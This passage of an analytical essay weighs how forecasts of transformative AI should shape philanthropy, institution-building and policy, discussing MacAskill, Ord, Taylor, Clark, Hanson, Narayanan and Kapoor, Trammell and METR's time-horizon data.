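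MacAskill already allows for some of this. He doesn't want donors to stop giving, and thinks there are good opportunities now for perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He distinguishes ordinary giving, investing in order to give later, and spending now to make later giving larger and more effective. He thinks the last of these will often be best. Carol N broadly agrees but thinks ordinary giving has much the same effect, because it starts organisations and helps funders learn what works. If that is right, a donor who follows MacAskill's advice on preparation may give much more than 5%.

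Carol N also thinks there is room for far larger gifts, citing the $20 billion that would go into the 2026 US election and probably much more in 2028. Those sums are evidence that politics can absorb money, but not that donations would produce wiser leaders. Another suggestion is $100 million for Manifund's own regranting programme, in which Manifund has an obvious interest. Effective Altruism Forum user Denkenberger, commenting on a copy of the post, suggested projects that are harder to postpone, such as growing crops under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. Denkenberger expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as AGI approaches, so these projects would need to be ready before then.

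The two sides also disagree about who will be in charge. MacAskill suggests that a donor could eventually hand the running of a foundation to "some aligned AI". Carol N replies that giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over, and would rather spend while people still have some power. This is a strong objection to saving money for alignment research. Donors should hand a foundation to an AI only if they can trust it, and by then much of the alignment problem must already be solved.

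The objection is weaker against saving for other purposes. In a later comment, Carol N explained that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are. He therefore values steering towards the best of them more than preventing extinction, and how to do this may become clearer once the explosion has begun. A donor with those priorities might save for a campaign on the rights of digital minds, while one who mainly fears extinction has much less reason to wait.

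MacAskill doesn't appear to have published the draft. At the end of November 2026, the newest article on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page was dated 23 June, and none of the newest papers on its *Our research* page were about saving philanthropic money. Readers therefore rely on Carol N's account for the 5% figure and can't check the full reasoning behind it.

To defend a figure that low, MacAskill would have to show that saved money will pay for things the new donors neglect, and that a foundation can quickly learn to spend it well. Carol N would have to show that current projects can absorb billions more without a steep fall in quality, and that the promised donations will arrive in time to replace what donors spend now. Coefficient Giving's sixfold growth in two years may provide some evidence, but it won't clearly favour either of them, because if the extra grants turn out well,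 they will suggest both that the field can use more money now and that a funder can expand quickly when it needs to.

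## The view that plans should cover both early and late arrival

Mowshowitz and MacAskill disagree about when donors should spend, but both plan mainly for an intelligence explosion that begins within about ten years. Toby Ord thinks the evidence is too weak to plan around any one period. In his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, he argues that people should replace both short and long timelines with broad ones, preparing for AI that transforms the world next year and also for AI that takes until the 2040s or later.

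### Why the forecast should be wide

Ord's main reason is that well-informed people still disagree, even as they revise their forecasts in response to new evidence. A forecaster who is confident in a narrow range of years has to believe that almost everyone whose forecast falls outside it is mistaken. Ord points out that when two experts disagree, each will have the worse view about half the time. Experts also know different things. An AI researcher understands how models improve and an economist has studied earlier waves of automation, so neither is well placed to dismiss the other.

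Many forecasters also admit to great uncertainty themselves. Ord cites a 2023 summary by Epoch AI in which every leading estimate had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known believers in short timelines, had an interval running from 2027 to some time after 2050 when Ord wrote. Kokotajlo was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord treats this as transformative AI and divides the forecast by US presidential term:

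| Presidential term | Chance that the milestone arrives in it |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

An official who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. A regulator that wasn't set up until January 2033 would still have a 37% chance of being ready in time.

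Ord's own forecast is wider. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

The claim that a rival is right half the time holds only if nothing distinguishes the two forecasters. Someone who has spent years modelling AI progress, or who works with unreleased models, may deserve more weight. But unequal weights can still leave both early and late arrival plausible. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance of transformative AI within five years and another gives 10%. With equal weights, the combined chance is 45%. If the first expert gets three times the weight of the second, it rises to 62.5%, which leaves a 37.5% chance of later arrival.

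Robert Wiblin raised a different doubt when he interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong* in July 2026. The AI Futures Project has modelled fast progress in much more detail than slow progress, so the long tails of its forecasts may be little more than an allowance for being wrong. Wiblin also couldn't tell whether a very late date meant that the technology was hard to build or that a war had destroyed civilisation. The difference matters to anyone founding an institution, because a treaty body might be useful if progress is slow, and might itself cause a delay, but probably wouldn't survive such a war.

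Expert opinion can also change faster than a slow project can respond. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that by the time he published a video about why many experts' timelines had lengthened, opinion was already swinging back. Ord's median was 2038 in both March and July 2026. Perhaps his forecast was broad enough to allow for the news in between, or perhaps he gave the news too little weight.

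### What the risk of early arrival costs a slow project

Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. After it came out, he believed for a while that there was no time for another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including planning, writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for readers to respond. Ord sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time, so a new book would keep 80% of the expected value it would have without the prospect of AI.

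This treats all of the book's benefit as arriving at once, five years after Ord starts. If the benefit instead arrived evenly from that point to 2038, while the chance that transformative AI had already come rose steadily from 20% to 50%, the book would keep about 65% of its value.

The result also depends more on the chance of arrival in the first five years than on how broad the forecast is. By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median was about four years away, so on his forecast the same book would lose more than half its value. Both men have broad timelines, but an author would still have to decide which to believe.

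Ord grants that direct work has an extra advantage while AI safety is still neglected, but he does not quantify it. The table below applies his forecast to projects of different lengths, assuming that each produces all its value at the end and is worthless if transformative AI comes first. The last column uses the factor of three that *Timelines to what?* gives to work done before 2029.

| Project pays off after | Chance that it is in time | How much better than quick work it must be | The same, if quick work now counts triple |
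|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 90% | 1.1 times | 3.3 times |
| 5 years | 80% | 1.25 times | 3.75 times |
| 12 years | 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 100 years | 10% | 10 times | 30 times |

Ord guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the second best. Under his forecast, such a project has to be between 1.25 and about 5 times better than the alternative to be worth choosing, depending on its length and on how much extra weight early work deserves. His guess is plausible, but nobody has measured how often people's options differ by that much.

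The last row is a reason for caution about projects meant to last a century. Few institutions produce nothing for a hundred years, so the true requirement would be lower, but Ord's argument is much stronger for a book or a new research field than for benefits that arrive in 2126.

In the interview, Ord made a stronger case for slow projects. According to the summary in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but this hardly matters if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord credits them with thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. Another example is AI governance, a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. When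 Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by the term.

These successes were picked out afterwards, and a fair estimate would include the movements that never grew. If only one attempt in twenty succeeds, an attempt that would achieve a thousand times as much as the ordinary option is still worth 50 times as much on average, but one that would achieve ten times as much is worth only half as much. Ord's argument therefore works best for projects that can keep growing without their founders' constant effort.

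### Preparing for a different world

A later arrival would also change what is worth building. If transformative AI comes in 2028, Ord expects much the same companies and politicians to be in charge as now. If it comes in 2035, a crash may have wiped out today's leading developers, and China may have built a strong chip industry, partly because US export controls gave it a reason to. Mass unemployment might have made voters hostile to AI.

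Ord therefore argues that people should be more open to plans that would fail in the politics of 2026, and less willing to give up their principles to please whoever is currently powerful. In the interview with Wiblin, he gave the example of starting a European alternative to the American AI companies. He said this would be pointless if transformative AI is two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away.

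He still wants some extra effort to go into preparing for early arrival, and thinks governments do far too little of this. He suspects the AI safety community already does a great deal, and may have gone from hedging against early arrival to betting on it.

### Where the same effort does the most good

Mia Taylor and William MacAskill have tried to compare how much an effort would achieve on different timelines. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, they consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research:

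- If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading US companies is very likely to be responsible. The explosion is probably abrupt and driven by software, and no binding international agreement is in place. The AI safety community has plenty of money but no time to spend most of it well.
- If it happens by the end of 2035, the United States probably still leads, though China may have overtaken it. Governments and companies have had years to get used to AI, and takeoff is probably slower.
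- If it happens by the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff is probably slower again, and people may have time to put large numbers of human-level AI systems to work on safety.

Taylor and MacAskill then distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future: raising the chance P that humanity avoids an AI takeover, and raising the value F of the future if it does. The expected value of the future is P × F, so raising P by a small amount ΔP is worth ΔP × F, and raising F by ΔF is worth P × ΔF. Preventing a takeover therefore achieves less if a dictator would rule the world afterward, and a treaty on sharing power achieves nothing if AI seizes control.

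To estimate F, they assume that nearly all its value lies in reaching one of the best possible futures, and they multiply together the chances of clearing four obstacles. Each chance is conditional on humanity having avoided a takeover and cleared the obstacles before it.

| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
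| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great-power war | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who hold other values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **F, as the note gives it** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

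On these figures, Taylor values the future 29% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, and MacAskill values it 54% more, which they round to 30–50%. Preventing a takeover in 2027 is therefore the better aim only for someone who could reduce the risk by that much more than in 2035. The future is also worth much more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2045. However, Taylor's percentages for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which cuts her gap between those two dates from 93% to about 75%.

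The top row shows why the middle date does best. Waiting lowers the risk from a US-led explosion but makes China more likely to gain overwhelming power. Taylor thinks a US-led explosion carries about a 22% risk of extreme concentration of power in 2027, falling to 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045 as takeoff slows and the world prepares. She puts the chance of China gaining overwhelming power at 10%, 30% and 50% for the same dates, and the risk of extreme concentration if it does at about 50%.

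But the top two rows account for very little of the 30–50%. If the bottom two rows were the same in 2027 as in 2035, the advantage of 2035 would shrink to about 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers in those rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure of his figures for the last row. Both started out expecting later futures to be better, and they admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put short timelines first. They think the general point that F matters is more important than the numbers.

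Taylor and MacAskill also base their advice on what each kind of person can do. They find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field, and so can start at once, could reduce takeover risk by at least 50% more on a short timeline than on a longer one. That would outweigh the lower value of the future on a short timeline, so they advise these people to focus on early arrival.

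Funders have more to gain from extra time, because more organisations could absorb tens of billions of dollars by 2035, and a slower takeoff would give them longer to buy AI labour. Taylor and MacAskill therefore suggest that funders who want to prevent a takeover should plan for a date near 2035.

People who want to improve the future beyond preventing a takeover should tentatively plan for AI to arrive around 2045, because humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover if AI comes late. They include many institution-builders, such as those designing protections against coups or better ways for societies to reason. Longer timelines also suit some slow projects to prevent takeover, such as building an AI safety community in China or supporting junior politicians who may later hold high office.

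These projects benefit from compounding. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But its influence might not grow with them. Many people in AI safety now work for or with the leading companies, and could lose that access if a government, especially China's, took over AI development.

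The note also leaves out how likely each date is. Someone who thinks 2045 is half as likely as 2035 should plan for 2045 only if the same effort would achieve more than twice as much in that case. An institution-builder could therefore agree with every number in the table and still reasonably plan for 2035.

### Policies that help either way

Another approach is to look for policies that are useful whenever AI arrives. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, considered these in "What if we're right about AI timelines? What if we're wrong?", an essay in Clark's newsletter *Import AI 405* (March 2025). He had been recommending what he calls "no regret" actions:

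- building up independent organisations that test AI systems
- helping governments monitor AI's effects on the economy
- investing in chip factories and electricity generation
- improving security at the leading AI companies

Clark thought all of these would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. But he worried that it might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and thought they would almost certainly not be enough if it did.

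The stronger measures he considered would have serious drawbacks if AI came late. Very strict security would make life miserable for staff and slow progress, and companies might later abandon it. Requiring outsiders to test a model before its release would make releasing it harder and could provoke a backlash, as SB 1047, a proposed California law, did in 2024. Dramatic public warnings about a particular misuse might get politicians' attention, but they could also give someone the idea, and if the misuse never happened, the same politicians would be harder to persuade next time.

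Not everyone would agree that Clark's first list contains only no-regret measures. More chips and electricity would probably speed up AI development, which people who fear an early takeover don't want. Clark's company also needs both. The case for independent testing and economic monitoring is stronger, because they take years to establish and would give governments better information on any timeline.

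Governments can also prepare for early and late arrival with separate measures. Ord compares them to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. Earthworks to divert the lava would take too long to help in an early eruption, so the town needs an evacuation plan immediately. It should also start on the earthworks now, so that it doesn't waste the extra time if the eruption comes late. For AI, the evacuation plan might be an emergency power to halt a dangerous training run, and the earthworks might be a treaty with a trained inspectorate. Ord warns ministers against choosing the expert date that suits them, and against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, since it may last until the event itself.

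### From a community's plan to one person's

Like Delaney, Ord would rather have people specialise than have each person prepare for every date, as long as somebody is working on each plausible period. He also lists, as a common mistake about timelines, choosing the plan that minimises regret. Someone who spends five years on a project that AI makes obsolete may feel like a "chump", but the decision could still have been right given what they knew.

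A community can achieve more when its members specialise, as an invented example shows. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and a community of 100 people can do three kinds of work. Safe work achieves 3 units of good per person whenever AI arrives. Work aimed at early arrival achieves 10 units per person if AI comes early and nothing if it comes late, and work aimed at late arrival achieves 10 units if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early. If everyone does safe work, the community achieves 300 units. If half specialise in early arrival and half in late arrival, it achieves 500 units whenever AI comes, although 50 people achieve nothing. Safe work would be better than this split only if it achieved more than 5 units per person.

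The example assumes that 50 people achieve half as much as 100, but in practice a project may need a minimum size to work. A donor who divides $10 million equally among five periods can't found an institute that needs $8 million. Coefficient Giving can pay for several such institutes. Covering every period is better advice for a large funder, or for many donors acting together, than for one small donor.

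People also need to know what others are doing before they can fill a gap. Ord suspects that the AI safety community undervalues projects that take five years or more, because he hears many more appeals for urgent work than for slow work. He admits that he doesn't know everything people are working on. If a hundred graduates concluded from his essay that slow work was neglected, they could create a shortage of urgent work.

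Ord's advice to individuals is clearest for people with unusual opportunities. A researcher who is already making progress on a present-day safety problem should continue, and a civil servant with a good chance of running a department in ten years shouldn't resign because AI might come first. Most people are in neither position. Someone choosing between joining a safety team and spending six years building a governance institute in Brussels has to ask how much more the institute would achieve if it were finished in time, and who would do the work in each case if they didn't. Knowing that the community needs both kinds of work doesn't answer either question.

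## The view that lasting institutions matter most

Ord prepares for a long wait as one of several possibilities. Others think a long wait is the most likely outcome, or that it is a mistake to plan around an intelligence explosion. The Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think in centuries, assumes that humanity's biggest problems need very long-term solutions. Managing an ecosystem or exploring space takes hundreds of years of follow-up, and projects with no organisation behind them have often faded within a generation. Long Now believes the world lacks institutions that can do this work, even though people can now change the planet in ways that last thousands of years.

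This explains why lasting institutions are valuable, but not why they should come before AI safety. There are three independent arguments for giving them that priority. The economist Robin Hanson fears that civilisation will decline before advanced AI arrives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, which would leave time to strengthen ordinary institutions. The economist Philip Trammell argues that patient donors should let their money grow while other people spend theirs.

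### Falling population and drifting culture

Hanson's argument begins with birth rates. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he told the podcaster Ivan that standard models of economic growth imply that innovation stops if population declines. In his view, the rate of innovation depends on current economic activity relative to all past activity. If activity fell by 1% a year forever, all future activity would equal only 100 years at the present level, so most of the inventions humanity would ever make might already exist.

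When Hanson looked for the cause of low fertility, he found shared norms, such as giving each child a great deal of attention and waiting until later in life to have children. He came to see these as symptoms of a failure in cultural evolution, the process by which people copy habits that work while groups with harmful habits shrink or disappear. He compares it to keeping a car on a winding road, and thinks four conditions have all worsened since 1700:

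| | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities | One or two hundred nations, with elites who increasingly share one culture |
| Penalty for harmful customs | War, famine or disease soon finished off a weakened community | Rich and peaceful societies can keep harmful customs for generations |
| Pace of change in the surroundings | World economy doubled about every 1,000 years | World economy doubles in less than 20 years |
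| Changes that cultures make to themselves | People tried to live as their parents had | Activists and youth movements seek change on purpose |

Hanson does not count differences in food, clothing or favourite films, because they have little effect on which cultures survive.

Hanson expects a decline like that of the Roman Empire. Population would fall first, then the economy, then innovation, and finally tolerance, which he thinks spread because the most successful societies had it. Insular religious groups with large families would eventually take over. The Amish have doubled about every 20 years for more than a century and now number 400,000, and Hanson says they would become dominant if this continued for another couple of centuries. At that rate there would be about 410 million Amish in 200 years and 13 billion in 300, so they would be dominant in two centuries only if almost everyone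 else dwindled.

Ivan objected that such groups constantly lose members to the mainstream, which might keep the mainstream going indefinitely. Many of Ivan's friends in San Francisco and New York have few children but had grandparents with large families. Hanson replied that this works only while the mainstream is big and attractive enough to draw people in. Neither estimated how many people leave, though whether the mainstream can sustain itself this way depends on that number.

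Hanson thinks extinction is unlikely, but he fears that open inquiry, democracy and gender equality will disappear for centuries. His reasons cast doubt on plans to preserve them in an archive, because a hostile successor would hunt down whatever offended it, and much industrial knowledge is lost when people stop practising it. He would rather attach a cherished value to something that helps the people who hold that value prosper. His favourite plan is to adopt futarchy, a form of government in which betting markets choose the policies, and give it a goal that people would make sacrifices for, such as having a million people live in space. He admits that this is a very big ask.

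If transformative AI came by 2035, the population argument would lose most of its force, since AI could do the research that a larger population would have done. Hanson accepts that AI would solve the fertility problem more easily, because companies can manufacture AIs until wages fall to the cost of running them. Competition would then be fierce again, but that would fix only one of the problems in the table. The values that AIs learned from people could also drift, in surroundings that changed even faster. Hanson could still argue for protecting open inquiry, but the protection would have to work within a few years.

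### Whether AI safety work started too early

In AI Impacts' September 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. He thought it was too early to put much effort into its risks, because people would later know more and have more money to spend. To illustrate his view that a field is worth building only shortly before it is needed, he asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war.

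He allowed an exception for a technology that might arrive without warning. If AI were equally likely to appear in any year, with an average wait of 200 years, the chance of it appearing in the next year would be 0.5%, which he thought high enough to justify acting at once. But he expected progress to come in many small steps, since the most-cited papers in every academic field receive only a small fraction of all citations, and the biggest single jumps in locomotive performance were small compared with the total improvement. If researchers had come halfway in seventy years, he thought they were very unlikely to cover the rest in five.

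This is a good argument about timing, but it requires a rough idea of how far AI still has to go. Hanson relied on people with long experience of AI, and said he would be very surprised if any of them thought it was almost there. Seven years later, Narayanan told a machine learning conference that he agreed with one version of the claim that AGI had already arrived. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that AI already has the potential to transform the economy, and that the remaining barriers lie in reliability, regulation and the way organisations work. Narayanan is a prominent critic of talk about superintelligence, so his agreement is strong evidence against a wait of a century or more.

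If transformative AI arrives in 2035, a field that began in 2019 will have had sixteen years to prepare. AI governance, one of Ord's examples, took about ten years to become a field. 2019 would then have been a sensible time to start by Hanson's own rule.

Hanson has not changed his conclusion. In *AI is Acceleration*, apparently from February 2026, he writes that recent events have taught people little about the social impact of AI. He argues that most worries about AI are worries about the future, which AI only brings forward. He says that descendants have always changed their values and eventually won most conflicts with their ancestors, and that any fast way to make more workers would lower wages to subsistence. He concludes that there is less point in thinking about AI in particular. He also told Ivan to expect a "big delay" before AI, because civilisation may decline first.

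For someone founding an institution, however, the speed of change matters most. An insurance scheme that takes twenty years to set up could cover job losses spread over a century, but not the same losses within five years. Hanson himself advises people to insure against suddenly losing their jobs to AI.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. They think the change will take decades because a better model is only the first of four stages. Companies must then turn the model into products, people must learn to use them, and finally organisations, laws and training must change.

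Narayanan illustrates the last stage with factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners who simply replaced the steam engine with electric power gained little. It took about forty years to work out that electricity could go wherever a machine needed it, to rearrange factories around the assembly line, and to change how employers trained, hired and fired workers.

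Narayanan and Kapoor do not plan around an intelligence explosion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a new medicine may need ten to fifteen years of clinical trials no matter how quickly an AI invents it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published the same year, replied that AI would start improving itself within two to ten years and that the resulting models would make such limits irrelevant. The disagreement is partly about how many of the limits are physical. A superintelligence couldn't make a patient age ten years in a month, but it might find a way to test a drug without waiting.

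### What 2026 has shown so far

The economic evidence has mostly favoured Narayanan and Kapoor. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (May 2026) accepted their account of the labour market. US growth was ordinary, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Young workers are a partial exception. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

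Narayanan's team also found a reason for slow adoption. They tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. The benchmarks they examined would give the same score to an agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks and an agent that fails at random on any task 30% of the time. A company can safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but the second is useless for unsupervised work.

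Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations about the technology have held up less well. In September 2025 they wrote that researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself. By July 2026 Narayanan was describing self-improvement as achievable in the laboratory, though he added that the term could cover anything from automated tuning to replacing every AI researcher in the world. In May 2026, in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three co-authors acknowledged growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

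Narayanan also said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great scientists. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. That is hard to reconcile with Narayanan's claim, but it fits better with his broader view that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as it can with a formal proof.

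Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that their thesis concerns adoption, so a new breakthrough doesn't refute it. Narayanan still defended it in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). The jobs figures don't refute the AI Futures Project either. If an intelligence explosion started inside a few AI companies, employment elsewhere could look normal until shortly before it began. A better test would be whether AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it, or whether slow experiments and human judgement hold it back.

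### Time to adapt, but not to every danger

Slow adoption of AI protects workers better than it protects the victims of an attack. A hospital may spend years redesigning its work around AI, but a criminal can use a new model to attack that hospital on the day the model is released. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They are replying to Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers may justify stopping companies from selling some products.

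They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, pay people who report security flaws, and help schools, hospitals and power grids use AI to test their defences. They argue that restricting the most capable models would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind. When worms began to spread across the internet, defenders responded with better browsers, automated testing and faster repairs, without needing to restrict access to computers.

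This view is weakest in assuming that institutions will use the time they have. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have done little to build resilience so far, and their guide describes air traffic control as stuck with mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. A donor who shares their view has good reason to help public bodies work better, but less reason to endow something for centuries. They decline to predict what would follow the world they describe, which would be as hard to plan for now as computers were at the start of the industrial revolution.

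Transformative AI by 2035 would seriously undermine their central claim, because a reorganisation that took forty years with electricity would have taken about eight with AI. Narayanan allows for this by saying that the framework holds unless and until there is some discontinuity, such as self-improving AI. A retraining programme designed for a generation of workers would then be far too slow. But DNA screening already running by 2030 would probably be more useful than ever, which means much of their practical advice would still hold even if their forecast were wrong.

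### Why a patient donor might invest

Trammell's argument starts from people's impatience, their tendency to value a benefit less merely because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference. People may also care less about their descendants than about themselves. He thinks donors should do what is best for people and their descendants together, which means being more patient than the people themselves would choose to be. Trammell restated this argument in the comments on Bouchard's *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025).

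An invented example shows how this can favour investment. Investments earn 5% a year, and most people value a benefit 2% less for each year they have to wait. They spend on themselves and their families until spending another dollar today seems as good to them as spending $1.05 next year. Because they discount next year's benefit by 2%, this implies that a dollar does nearly 3% less good next year than it does today. A donor with no time preference doesn't apply that discount, so for them spending $1.05 next year does 2% more good than spending $1 today.

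Over a century, one dollar grows to about $131. Each of those dollars does about a seventeenth as much good as a dollar spent today, so waiting achieves about 7.5 times as much as spending now. The whole gain comes from the 2% difference in patience. A 2% chance each year of losing the money, to confiscation or to trustees who abandon its purpose, would cancel it.

Trammell expects that, until patient donors control a large share of all the money meant for the people they want to help, giving at some later time will be better than giving now. He does not conclude that donors should wait forever, or for exactly a hundred years. He accepts that a government might seize the fund in any given year, but thinks such risks probably don't outweigh the main argument.

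If transformative AI ended the opportunity after eight years, the donor in the example would gain only 18% by waiting until then. A 15% chance that the money became useless before it was spent would cancel that gain. MacAskill's case for saving still holds if transformative AI arrives early, because he expects it to produce enormous investment returns and better things to buy, whereas Trammell's case depends on a small advantage that needs many decades to grow.

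### Two objections to waiting a century

Yarrow Bouchard's first objection is that the beneficiaries would rather have the money now. If a donor puts $10 billion into a fund that grows by 7% a year, it will be worth $8.68 trillion in 100 years. But if the donor gave the $10 billion to poor people today, they could put it in the same fund, and in 2126 they or their heirs would have the same $8.68 trillion. They could also spend some of it on food or medicine instead, and Bouchard argues that if they did, it would probably be because spending helped them more.

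Trammell's assumption about descendants is a direct reply to Bouchard's argument. The people who receive the money today can choose to spend it all, and their great-grandchildren have no say. Bouchard's argument is strong if the aim is to help people alive now, but it doesn't show that their choices are best for everyone who comes after them.

Bouchard's second objection is that saving lives may become much more expensive. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million people today. If the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million in 2126. The $8.68 trillion would then save about 1.2 million people, 36% fewer than the $10 billion would save today.

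The result depends on how quickly the cost of saving a life rises. Waiting would save more lives if the cost in 2126 were below about $4.8 million, a more than 860-fold increase. A forum user, groundsloth, pointed out that some large region might stay poor because of bad government, in which case the money could go there. Bouchard doubts that anyone can estimate such things a century ahead. This is a better objection than the calculation, but it also counts against confident estimates in favour of waiting.

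The law may rule out patient philanthropy for some donors. Bouchard cites the philosopher David Thorstad for the claim that most Western democracies forbid it, and thinks they are right to, since a fund that grew faster than the economy would gather ever more wealth and power. Hanson, by contrast, blames a British court ruling from the late 1800s for stopping foundations that only reinvest their money. Without such rules, he thinks, these foundations would have grown until they pushed interest rates down to the growth rate of the economy, and investors would have had more reason to care about the distant future. If he is right, a large number of patient foundations would also eliminate the above-growth returns that made each of them worth founding.

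### Caring about the far future without saving

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt tentatively accepts Trammell's reasoning about global poverty, but denies that people who care about the far future should therefore save. Money spent on research, careers, books or building a movement is an investment if it later brings in more people and money for the same purpose. Writing in about 2020, he believed that the resources devoted to the long-term future had grown much faster than the stock market over the previous twenty years.

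Patience also makes some slow projects more attractive. Cotton-Barratt suggested that better voting systems, education, political debate or norms against corruption might multiply the original resources tenfold every 20 years for 60 years. These figures are guesses, but they imply growth of about 12% a year, well above the 7% in Bouchard's example. Someone who expects a decisive event within decades might prefer to keep cash ready for it. Cotton-Barratt therefore thought the case for saving was slightly stronger for people with urgent concerns than for patient people.

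This is a stronger case for lasting institutions than the example of an investment fund, because the institution itself produces the return. The case would be much weaker if transformative AI came by 2035. At the same steady rate, resources would grow only about 2.5-fold in eight years, and a campaign to change a voting system may achieve nothing until the law changes.

The growth also has to stay under the control of people who share the donor's aims. When a poor family buys an iron roof with a cash gift, the money soon spreads through the economy to people with no special interest in the donor's goals. A movement that recruits committed successors can keep investing in its cause. If a donor endows a professorship in the ethics of future generations, the gift will produce a century of growth only if later holders of the post still care about the subject.

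## How soon transformative AI is forecast to arrive

Trammell's fund and Cotton-Barratt's reform campaigns both need decades to achieve their aims. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project concluded that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers sometime in 2027. Other forecasters give dates in the 2030s or 2040s, though often for different milestones. Although nobody can check these dates in advance, readers can check how each forecaster gets from the evidence to a date and which assumptions change the date most.

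### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

Many forecasts start from a graph by METR, which times human professionals on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. Wiblin explains that the horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that, and the faster rate is an eightfold increase per year. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. They had reached the top of METR's scale, because METR couldn't design standard tasks fast enough to keep up.

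Wiblin thinks the graph makes AI look closer to running a company than it is. The tasks have clear specifications. Coding is only one part of AI research, and it is the skill AI companies have worked on hardest. METR's human testers were also new to the software. An employee who knew it well might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time, which would cut a 20-hour horizon to two hours. But if the horizon keeps doubling every four months, the models would make up that difference in about 13 months.

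Reliability may be a bigger problem. METR's rule of thumb is that when models succeed half the time on tasks of a given length, they always complete about a third of those tasks, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks they sometimes complete, so a company would still need people for the ones they always fail.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model used METR's graph to forecast when the Automated Coder, the first of the group's three milestones, would arrive. The forecasters chose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, then estimated when AI would reach it, allowing for growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms. Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. The model forecast superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could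 be last technology humanity ever builds'*.

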